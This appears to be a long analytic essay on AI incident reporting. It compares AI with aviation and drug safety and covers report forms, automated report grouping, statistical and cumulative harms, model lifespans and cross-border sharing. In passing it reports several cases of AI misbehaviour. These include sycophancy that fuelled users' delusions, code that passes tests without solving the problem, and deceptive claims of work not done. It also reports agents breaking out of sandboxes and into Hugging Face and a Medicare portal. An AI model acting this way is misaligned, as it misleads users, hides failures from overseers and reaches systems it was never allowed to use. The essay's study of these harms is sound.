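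An AI reporting system still has to do some counting, because developers need to know which faults to fix first. Once a report has revealed a fault, the developer can search its stored traces for other cases, which is a better way to count than aviation had when ASRS began. Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs in July 2026 was a search of this kind. Twelve reports about a wrong dose are almost useless for estimating how often the chatbot gives it, but a search of the logs could give a fairly good estimate.

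The search works best for something specific, such as a command or a web address. Bad advice is harder to find because it can take many forms. Users may also have deleted the conversations, and the developer has no logs to search for open-weight models running elsewhere.

Hospitals have long collected more reports of minor events than they can use, so volume alone doesn't make AI different. AI reports may even be easier to condense. If two people get the same wrong dose from the same version of a chatbot, they have probably run into the same fault, whereas two hospital patients can fall for unrelated reasons, such as a wet floor and a sedative.

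### Forms that software can read

A computer can group reports more easily if they all give the model's name and version in the same place. But the forms for the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ranged from seven fields, on OpenAI's bug bounty form, to 53, on MITRE's. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, where the user was and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

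People who file reports want short forms, which makes it hard to collect the detail that recipients want. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed to satisfy both groups. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows only the questions that fit the earlier answers. For instance, someone reporting a harmless mistake isn't asked about attackers.

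The program then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information so that other software can interpret it. If the report names a model, the program suggests which developer, security bodies and incident databases should receive it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that without such a program, a researcher who finds a flaw in a dozen companies' models could spend a day or more filling in forms.

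Longpre and colleagues count 22 kinds of information that FLARE-AI covers, one more than the OECD's form and more than any of the others. They chose the criteria, so the comparison is likely to favour FLARE-AI. A better test would be whether it leads people to send more reports and recipients to handle them faster, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. When FLARE-AI was released in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

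Security researchers who tried early versions asked for an "unknown" option where it was missing. Someone who has to enter a model's version without knowing it will guess, and the guess will look just like a fact in the database.

Machine-readable forms would let an analyst see at once that 400 complaints involving a drug all concern the same model version, released on Tuesday. But FLARE-AI keeps no central copies of reports, so another organisation would have to collect the complaints first.

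### Grouping reports automatically

Russo and colleagues tested whether software could match new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database, a task editors do by hand. They used 3,805 reports, mostly news stories and similar accounts, that editors had linked to 815 incidents. A small language model turned each report and each incident into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. The program then ranked the incidents by how close their numbers were to the report's.

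The best model put the right incident among its top three for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard method that matches the words in the texts. When the researchers added the training reports in date order, the best model's score rose from 92.1% with the first batch to 95.3% with all five. They call the improvement consistent, although the score fell to 88.3% with the third batch.

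These are good results for a tool that suggests matches to an editor, but weaker evidence that software could sort confidential reports by itself. Every report in the test belonged to an incident in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new kind of failure. News stories also contain names and places that make matching easier. For example, two stories in the data describe a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, which would be hard to confuse with another incident. De-identification removes many such details from confidential reports.

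Putting a new fault into a familiar group is also a worse mistake than splitting one fault into two groups, because nobody might read the misfiled report, while a split only wastes some of an analyst's time. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that similarly worded reports may have different causes. It would be safer to set the program to create too many groups than too few, and to have a person read every report that fits badly into its group.

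Larger language models might do better at recognising causes, and Russo and colleagues suggest trying them. NASA has funded work that uses such models to look for resilient behaviour in ASRS reports, such as learning from one event how to prepare for the next. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System* proposes applying the technique to other safety reporting systems. An AI reporting system would need to measure how often its sorting model was wrong, preferably on failures the model had never seen. It should also avoid using a model to sort reports about itself, since the reported fault might also affect the sorting.

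### Reading a few cases closely

Once software has grouped the reports, analysts can read a few from each group. Suppose an analyst reads 30 reports chosen at random from a group of 5,000. If a tenth of the reports in the group have a different cause from the rest, the analyst has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 26%. A small sample can therefore show whether most of the reports in a group belong together, but it will probably miss a cause that only a few of them share.

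Random sampling is even worse at finding rare failures among ordinary interactions. If one interaction in a million fails, an office that read 10,000 a day would find about one failure every 100 days. A person or a filter has to narrow the search first.

ASRS analysts choose reports for full analysis by judgement, not at random, which suits a system meant to find lessons. NASA also publishes sets of 50 reports that analysts have checked for relevance to a subject, such as fatigue among airline crews. A training manager can read fifty well-chosen accounts in a day or two, and they are probably enough to show how tired pilots make mistakes. A similar set on AI agents that escape their sandboxes would be useful to any developer.

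ASRS also studies some subjects in more depth. Since 2007 it has examined encounters with wake vortices, the rough air behind an aircraft, and recorded details such as the spacing between aircraft and the runway layout. Those details don't belong on a form meant for every kind of aviation incident. An AI reporting system could likewise keep its general form short and ask further questions once analysts knew what they were looking for.

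### What fields leave out

A tick-box form can record that staff reviewed an alert and took no action, as happened at OpenAI in June, but not why. Other companies need to know the reasons to avoid the same mistake, and Billings looked for those reasons in narratives.

Even automatic sorting works better with the full account. When Russo and colleagues gave their program only the titles of reports, its score fell from 98.2% to 77.2%. A title isn't the same as a set of ticked boxes, but the result suggests that shortening reports to make them easier to process can make automatic sorting worse.

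Categories also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods drawn up before transformers, the design behind today's language models. Changing the list makes new figures hard to compare with old ones. People can reasonably disagree about where an incident belongs, so the AI Incident Database accepts several classification schemes, but its editors haven't applied any of them to every entry.

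A free-text question with too little guidance may get an answer such as "the AI was wrong", which analysts can't use. A form could ask for the few facts that software needs, then ask what the person expected, what happened instead and why they think it happened. If the receiver keeps the full de-identified answers, not just the ticked boxes, software can sort old reports again whenever the categories change.

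## Finding harms that no single report can show

Even a very good report form collects only what somebody noticed. An AI system can also do harm that nobody involved could describe, because each person affected sees something ordinary. This happens in three main ways:

- Statistical harm comes from a faulty or biased decision rule. A lender's software refuses slightly too many people, or too many from one group, and each refusal looks like any other.
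- Cumulative harm builds up in one person over weeks or months, such as dependence on a chatbot or a false belief that it keeps encouraging. No single conversation need be alarming.
- Thinly spread harm costs each person very little but adds up. If an assistant wastes a minute a week for each of 100 million people, they lose about 1.7 million hours a week between them, and hardly anyone would bother to report it.

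Some definitions of an incident leave these harms out. Sidhu and colleagues note that AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents, defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event". The OECD's definition also allows for a "series of events", which could cover a slow harm, but somebody still has to recognise that the events are connected.

### Twenty thousand extra refusals

Suppose a lender replaces its screening tool, and wrongful refusals rise from 2.0% to 2.2% of decisions. Over 10 million decisions, the new tool wrongly refuses 220,000 people instead of 200,000. Nobody can tell which people make up the extra 20,000. Even an applicant who proves their refusal was wrong has only a 1 in 11 chance of being one of them.

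Complaints wouldn't reliably reveal the wrongful refusals either. If one in every 100 wrongly refused applicants complained, complaints would rise from 2,000 to 2,200, but a news story about the lender could easily cause the same rise.

An analyst can find the change by comparing the two tools' error rates, given enough cases. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two rates p1 and p2, the number of cases needed in each group is about

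n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, n is about 81,000. The lender handles that many applications in less than 1% of its 10 million decisions. An outside body with a few hundred complaints has no chance.

The calculation changes a lot if the harm falls on one group. Suppose all 20,000 extra refusals fall on a minority that makes up 5% of applicants. Their rate of wrongful refusal rises from 2% to 6%, and an analyst could detect the increase with about 370 applicants from the group under each tool. But the analyst has to know who belongs to the group and think of checking it. Whether or not the harm falls on one group, somebody must also work out which refusals were wrong, which can be harder than the statistics.

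### A health-care algorithm that looked fair

The best-known case of statistical harm predates chatbots. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital with what later happened to them.

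| What they compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses at the score that qualified automatically | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Health-care costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Health-care costs in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Black patients at the qualifying score had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. If the score measured health fairly, the two groups would have been equally ill on average. The researchers estimated that closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

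The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and it didn't use race. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The cost predictions were roughly accurate for both groups, so someone who checked them against actual costs would have found little wrong.

Doctors were in a position to notice the bias because they could see records and insurance claims for the patients they considered, but each of them saw individual patients and not the pattern. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who ended up in the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score. So the doctors, though trained, corrected only a little of the bias, and Obermeyer and colleagues don't mention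 a complaint from any of them.

The researchers could find the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely have together. They then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Once found, the problem was fairly easy to fix. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

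### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

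OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. Those who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

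A reporting system that relies on complaints from users would have trouble detecting a fault that pleases them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's first statement on the problem, in which OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Repeated agreement from a chatbot can make someone nearly certain of an idea they first thought unlikely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that they have made a great scientific discovery, and treats the chatbot as an adviser that is right four times out of five. If they take each agreement as fresh evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or four. Four agreements raise the 1% to 72%, and seven raise it to over 99%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence.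 *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a more elaborate model to argue that sycophancy can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly. Neither calculation measures how often this happens to real people.

### What the figures on distress can't settle

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 900 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave in February 2026, these shares would come to about 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the others, with some overlap.

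The estimates can't show whether ChatGPT harmed any of these people. Some of them would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI gave no figures for similar people who didn't use a chatbot. It also warned that small changes in measurement could change the estimates substantially, and that later figures might not be comparable. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%, which is encouraging, but it didn't measure what happened to the users.

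Studies from 2026 have added detail but have not closed this gap. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four described a suicide. Among the 64 people whose length of use was known, the median was 12 months, which fits a harm that builds up slowly.

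Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most put it between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this period began with the sycophantic update and a new feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations, but also that more people were using chatbots by then. They began collecting the accounts in August 2025, so recent cases may have been more likely to reach them. They rightly call their findings preliminary and do not claim to establish a rate or a cause.

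Other researchers have had similar sampling problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that every participant's chatbot had professed romantic or strong platonic affection and had misrepresented its sentience or abilities. All the participants had reported harm, though, so the logs can't show whether chatbots say the same things to heavy users who aren't harmed. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) found that about 2.56% of the online discussion it studied concerned delusions linked to sycophancy, but nobody can convert that share of discussion into a share of users.

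Heavy use is another ambiguous clue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which signs of emotional dependence were more common among heavy users. Heavy use may cause dependence, but people who are already lonely may also use chatbots more.

### Why drug safety is a closer model than aviation

Aviation's reporting system developed around events that somebody could see, such as a crash or an aircraft at the wrong altitude. When an AI harm is just as visible, the same methods work. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a study that drew 24 detailed sources of risk from public reports on the first self-driving car crash to kill a pedestrian. Transport regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings. Most entries in the AI Incident Database have no such investigation behind them. The entries also come from the news, so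 slow or invisible harms are probably missing more often than crashes.

Aviation also has slow harms, such as cracks that grow in an aircraft's skin over years. Airlines look for these cracks in scheduled inspections rather than waiting for a pilot to report one, which is why Southwest's missed inspections mattered.

Drug regulators face a problem closer to the one chatbots pose. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for more than five years before its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. A trial had found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events compared with a placebo. Heart attacks are common among older people anyway, so doctors had little reason to blame the painkiller when a patient had one.

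Medicine has two main ways of finding side effects that are hard to tell apart from ordinary illnesses. In signal detection, analysts compare the reports about one drug with the reports about all the others. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention liver damage and only 1% of the reports about other drugs do, the fivefold difference is a reason to investigate but not proof, since publicity about a side effect leads to more reports of it. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who take the drug and similar people who don't, and compare how many in each group fall ill.

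These methods suit diffuse AI harm much better than ASRS does, but hospital incident reporting has the same weakness as ASRS because it depends on staff noticing a mistake. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) proposes adapting drug monitoring to AI. The adapted system would compare users with others at the same stage of life, because a long session that is harmless for an adult might be a sign of dependence in an adolescent. A single severe finding could trigger action where many minor ones would not.

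The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill has a fixed composition and a recommended dose, while a chatbot's behaviour depends on the user and changes with each update. No stated limit defines safe use of a chatbot, and people may use several at once. But developers can release an update to randomly chosen users first, as OpenAI did in its A/B test, whereas drug regulators often have to study whoever happened to take a drug. Random assignment made OpenAI's test a good design for finding harm, but the test measured whether people liked the update and probably ended too soon to show the effects of months of use.

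### Denominators, comparison groups and data

Population monitoring would need three things that a confidential reporting system doesn't supply.

- Denominators. ChatGPT was the chatbot in 68% of the accounts Morrin and colleagues studied, but this may only reflect how many people use it. To compare the risk of two chatbots, researchers need the number of users of each, preferably by age, length of use and model version.
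- Comparison groups. Researchers need to follow people who use a chatbot heavily, people who use it little and people who don't use one, and to record their health before they start. Otherwise they can't separate harm caused by the chatbot from illness that led someone to it.
- Access to developers' data. Suppose an update raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%. By the same formula as before, detecting this would take about 2.4 million users in each group. A large developer could do it in a week, and a university that had to recruit volunteers couldn't do it at all.

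Developers have the conversations, but they don't usually know who later lost a job or went to hospital. Software can scan a chatbot's replies for warning signs, and *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for eight of them that work without access to the model's internals. These detectors measure the chatbot's behaviour, so researchers would still have to follow users over time to learn which patterns lead to harm.

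Linking conversations to medical records would be a serious intrusion, and many people would refuse. A narrower study could ask volunteers for permission, or let approved researchers run their analysis inside a secure system and take away only the totals. The researchers should also not depend on the developer for money. *The Watchtower Imperative* makes this a strict condition. For tools that make decisions about people, the deployer may be an easier source of data. Obermeyer and colleagues got their data by working with a hospital, and approached the manufacturer only after they had the result.

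### Where the first hint comes from

Defenders of incident reporting can answer that somebody has to suspect a harm before anyone designs a study of it, and that individual reports usually prompt the suspicion. The sycophantic update supports this argument. OpenAI's tests and its A/B test missed the problem, though a few testers sensed it. OpenAI then monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also links the withdrawal to complaints. Morrin and colleagues knew of no surveillance data on such severe effects at the time, and the accounts they analysed came from a support group's web form.

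Reports provide less dependable hints when the harm affects the person who would report it. Relatives, partners and friends wrote 90 of the 185 accounts, and they mentioned that the person had lost insight into their condition 38 percentage points more often than the people affected did. Part of that gap may exist because relatives report the worst cases. But someone who is convinced that a chatbot has become conscious is unlikely to report a malfunction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue more generally that the most worrying AI failures weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. They don't estimate how common this is, but the risk is a good reason for a reporting form to invite accounts from family and friends.

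The reply is much weaker for statistical harm. Researchers found the bias in the health-care algorithm by comparing records. The patients it passed over couldn't have known that equally ill White patients tended to score higher, so Sidhu and colleagues go too far in claiming that only the people affected can bring diffuse harm to light. A regulator that waited for a first hint might have waited indefinitely, so tools that make decisions about large numbers of people need routine checks whether or not anybody complains.

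For chatbots, reports and monitoring would work best together. A reporting system should accept vague accounts, including a tester's feeling that a model is slightly off, and pass recurring worries to people who can measure the suspected problem. After the April update, OpenAI promised to let such impressions block a release even when the figures looked good. That would be sensible, since delaying an update for a week does little harm compared with finding out a year later that the tester was right.

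## Turning reports into fixes before the model is replaced

A lesson about an aircraft can stay useful for decades because airlines keep flying the same type. They have flown versions of the Boeing 737 since 1968. When the FAA finds a dangerous fault that other aircraft of the same type probably share, it issues an airworthiness directive, which sets out what operators must inspect, repair or stop doing, and by when. The directive binds everyone who flies the type, including anyone who buys the aircraft later.

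Even a binding directive can be too narrow. In 1987 the FAA ordered inspections of some of the skin joints on early 737s, although Boeing had recommended checking more. The next year a 19-year-old Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large section of its roof in flight, and a flight attendant died. The NTSB traced the break to a joint that the directive had left out.

Medical products also stay in use for a long time. Doctors still prescribe the blood thinner warfarin, which American regulators approved in 1954. The regulators added their strongest kind of warning, about bleeding, in 2006. A pacemaker often runs for about ten years before a surgeon replaces it.

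### Ninety days in the life of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), and retired it from ChatGPT 174 days later, on October 14 (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

According to Axios, SAFE's draft rules would give members 90 days to report what they had done to fix a problem. For an incident on the day GPT-5.5 launched, the report on the fix would have been due on July 22. By then, 52% of the model's time in ChatGPT was over, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been out for 13 days. For any incident after July 16, the report would have been due after GPT-5.5 had left ChatGPT.

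If incidents are spread evenly over a model's life of L days, and each update is due D days later, the share of updates due after the model is retired is D/L. The table shows this share for three models, using the 90-day deadline.

| Model | Time in ChatGPT for most users | Days | Updates due too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 to February 13, 2026 | 190 | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 to March 11, 2026 | 119 | 76% |
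| GPT-5.5 | April 23 to October 14, 2026 | 174 | 52% |

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a model can stay in use after it is removed from ChatGPT. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* notes that businesses with products built on GPT-5.5 could keep using it through OpenAI's API, which connects their software to its models. OpenAI was also still offering a version of GPT-5.5 to life scientists at the end of October.

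Some versions last much longer in the API. The original GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release, according to a reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. *Deprecation notice*, another forum post, lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that OpenAI planned to keep until October 2026. These lifespans leave enough time to act on a report, but they are far shorter than an aircraft's.

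### Changes under the same name

A model can change without getting a new name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. The share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. This drop overstates the decline in the code itself, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, but a business whose software expected plain code would still have seen a failure.

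A more recent case involved no change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers and made the answers worse. The fault affected about 0.8% of requests in early August 2025, and 16% in the worst hour of August 31, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic. Anthropic's tests hadn't caught the problem, and staff had trouble telling the early complaints apart from the usual ones.

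OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list five changes to GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT between January 10 and February 10, 2026. Three changed the model's thinking time. In one of these, on January 10, OpenAI meant to shorten thinking time for the Standard and Light settings but mistakenly shortened it for Extended too, which people choose for harder questions. The first entry about this is dated February 4, when OpenAI restored the old setting. A user who complained in late January that GPT-5.2 had become careless might have been right, but nothing in the release notes at the time would have supported the complaint.

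OpenAI announces many of its deliberate changes, but its descriptions often don't help an investigator much. On May 28 it updated GPT-5.5 Instant, the default choice in ChatGPT according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. The announcement described the new answers as easier to read and more natural, but nobody could tell from that whether the update had made the model more or less likely to give a wrong dose.

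The name on the screen may also cover several models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT in October, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna, and anyone who chose the Pro reasoning option got GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). An old conversation may also continue on a different model from the one that wrote it. OpenAI moved older chats to GPT-5.5 and warned that answers might differ when people continued them.

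### What a new version inherits

Some lessons stop being useful when a model is replaced. If one update makes a chatbot confuse two drugs, other developers can learn little from that fact once the update is gone. But developers keep a lot when they replace a model, including their training methods, monitoring and test environments.

Replacing a model can leave a cause of an incident in place. After the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, replacing either model would have left the mistaken internet connection open for the next one. Similarly, a new model at OpenAI would not have changed the on-call staff's advice in June to let the agents carry on.

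Permissions can outlast a model as well. Before removing GPT-5.4 from the models subscribers could use in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI (2026) told customers to switch their custom agents and scheduled tasks to newer models. A customer who changes only the model presumably leaves the agent's passwords and access rights as they were, so if GPT-5.4 could delete the wrong folder, the new model could too.

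It is harder to show that a fault in training has persisted, but several failures have come back in later models. Eighteen months after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI changed GPT-6 for some users to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot. Flattery is milder than encouraging anger or delusions, and the cause may be different. Still, any developer that trains models on answers people like should expect each new version to have some tendency to flatter.

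System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety tests, describe other failures that recur in newer models, though less often. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports that both models were about two-thirds less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write code that passes the tests it is given without solving the problem. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor flagged deceptive reasoning, such as claiming to have done work that the model hadn't done, in 4.8% of answers from the older o3 and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning model. OpenAI's agents were still trying to work out how to satisfy an automatic scorer when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

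Factual errors also became less common with a newer model. 9to5Mac reports that in an internal OpenAI evaluation on financial, medical and legal questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68% fewer answers with at least one factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

These figures are the developers' own and come from tests that may miss failures in real use. OpenAI (2026) notes in GPT-5.5's system card that most results in its cards come from offline evaluations. A model can do well in such tests and still misbehave once it can use live tools or interact with other agents.

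A new version may also be built on the same underlying model as the old one. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI built the versions in between without fully retraining the base model. Any flaw in that model could have passed from one version to the next. It would therefore be a mistake to close a report just because the developer has retired the version it names.

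### Repairing every copy at once

Developers can repair a model much faster than airlines can repair a fleet, because mechanics have to work on each aircraft. Medical devices can be just as slow to fix. In 2017 American regulators approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers, and each patient had to visit a clinic to receive it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it there without users having to do anything.

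In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitors had detected an increase in flagged content. Earlier, it had begun withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o three days after it finished releasing it. A regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft that quickly, but repairing one usually takes far longer, and the grounding of the 737 Max lasted 20 months in the United States.

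This is a large advantage, and it makes the 90-day deadline less worrying, because the users of a hosted model may be safe long before anyone writes the report. But a developer can spread a mistake just as fast, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A quick repair can also leave other developers uninformed. OpenAI announced the o4-mini withdrawal in a single sentence, saying the update was meant to change the length of answers. It didn't mention what kind of content the monitors had flagged, or why an update about length had produced more of it, so another developer planning a similar update would have learned almost nothing from the announcement.

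Repairs don't always reach every user. The October change to GPT-6's flattery didn't apply to the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Many businesses choose a dated version in the API so that its behaviour won't change, and a repair to a newer version doesn't help them until they switch.

OpenAI can make customers switch to a new version by shutting the old one down. It promises to email affected customers first, so it already has a way to warn them about an incident. A shutdown is the closest thing AI has to an airworthiness directive, because no customer can ignore it. But it binds only OpenAI's customers. OpenAI can't order Google to check its models for the same fault, the way the FAA can order every airline to check its planes.

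Developers don't have this power over downloaded copies of open-weight models, such as the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. Boeing can't alter an aircraft it has sold, but the FAA has a register of American aircraft and can order their owners to fix them, whereas nobody has a register of everyone running gpt-oss. But an investigator with a copy of the weights can still run the same model in ten years, which is often impossible with a hosted model.

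### What to record before the model goes

Suppose an engineer in 2028 finds a 2026 report of an AI agent that deleted a customer's files. The model has gone, and she wants to know whether her company's new agent could do the same. A report that reads "GPT-5.5 deleted the wrong folder" gives her little to work with. She would need the following:

- The exact version, the date and time, and how the customer reached the model. A general name isn't enough. The developer who started the *Clarification needed* thread wanted to know whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated version behind it, and which model it would then mean.
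- The parts of the failure that didn't belong to the model, such as a password that gave access to every folder or an alarm that nobody checked. She can look for these in her own system today.
- A test that she can run on another model, with a copy of the folders, the instructions and a statement of what the agent should have done. Invented files would do, as long as the agent still makes the mistake with them.
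- How often the agent failed. If it deleted the wrong folder in 6 of 200 runs, and her agent gets through 200 runs without doing so, her agent almost certainly fails less often.
- What the developer changed, and where. If it retrained the model, the next model may not inherit the repair. If it limited the agent's password to one folder, the repair should last until somebody changes the password's permissions.

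The person who files the report won't know most of this. A customer can supply the time, the instructions and what went wrong, but the developer has to add the rest while it still has the model. The receiver should therefore ask for the test as soon as it accepts a serious report, rather than wait for the final account of the repair.

Getting developers to respond to reports may be the hardest step. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began asking companies to respond publicly to the incidents it lists. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had a response by March 2025. A confidential receiver might get more responses, since these companies were being asked to answer for failures that were already public.

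Someone also has to run the old tests on each new model. The developer can best do this before release, and an outside body could keep a copy of the tests and check the results. If the developer never found the cause of a failure, the record should say that the model was retired with the cause unknown. If the case were marked as fixed, engineers working on later models would have a reason to skip the test.

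## Sharing reports across borders without a treaty

Engineers can learn from a past failure only if the report reaches them, and many of them work in other countries. Countries agreed on how to share findings from aviation accidents long before ASRS existed. Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention in 1944, and nearly every country has joined since. ICAO writes the detailed standards in the convention's annexes.

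Annex 13 covers accident investigations, which are meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries of the aircraft's registration, airline, designer and manufacturer, and each may send a representative to take part. When an Air India Boeing 787 crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people, India led the investigation and the United States took part because Boeing is American. The lead country sends a draft report to the others, which normally have 60 days to comment, and it should publish a final version within a year.

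Annex 19, which dates from 2013, deals with safety data. It requires countries to have a voluntary reporting system and, with some exceptions, to stop anyone from using the reports to punish the people who sent them. A country that can't or won't follow a standard in an annex may keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference.

### What AI has instead

AI has several partial arrangements. Outside the EU, none of them yet obliges one government to warn another about a particular incident.

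In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework, which Sidhu and colleagues say is meant as a global benchmark for different countries and industries. It offers a shared definition and set of questions, but nobody has to use it.

The EU's reporting duties are much stronger. Its 27 members share one definition of a serious incident, and a foreign company that sells a high-risk system in the EU will have to report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. That duty starts only in December 2027, and the AI Act doesn't require the authority to pass a warning on to countries outside the EU, such as Brazil or Japan.

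The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it agree to exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty sets no deadline or threshold for reporting an incident, and it leaves out much research and development. In 2024, nine countries and the EU also formed a network of government AI safety institutes, which has mostly worked on how to test models.

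The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text uses the term "SI incidents", because President Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines "incident".

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November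 19. Afterwards, Bessent singled out an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which contains no news of the channel.

### Three months from the break-in to the prime minister's office

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before the breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

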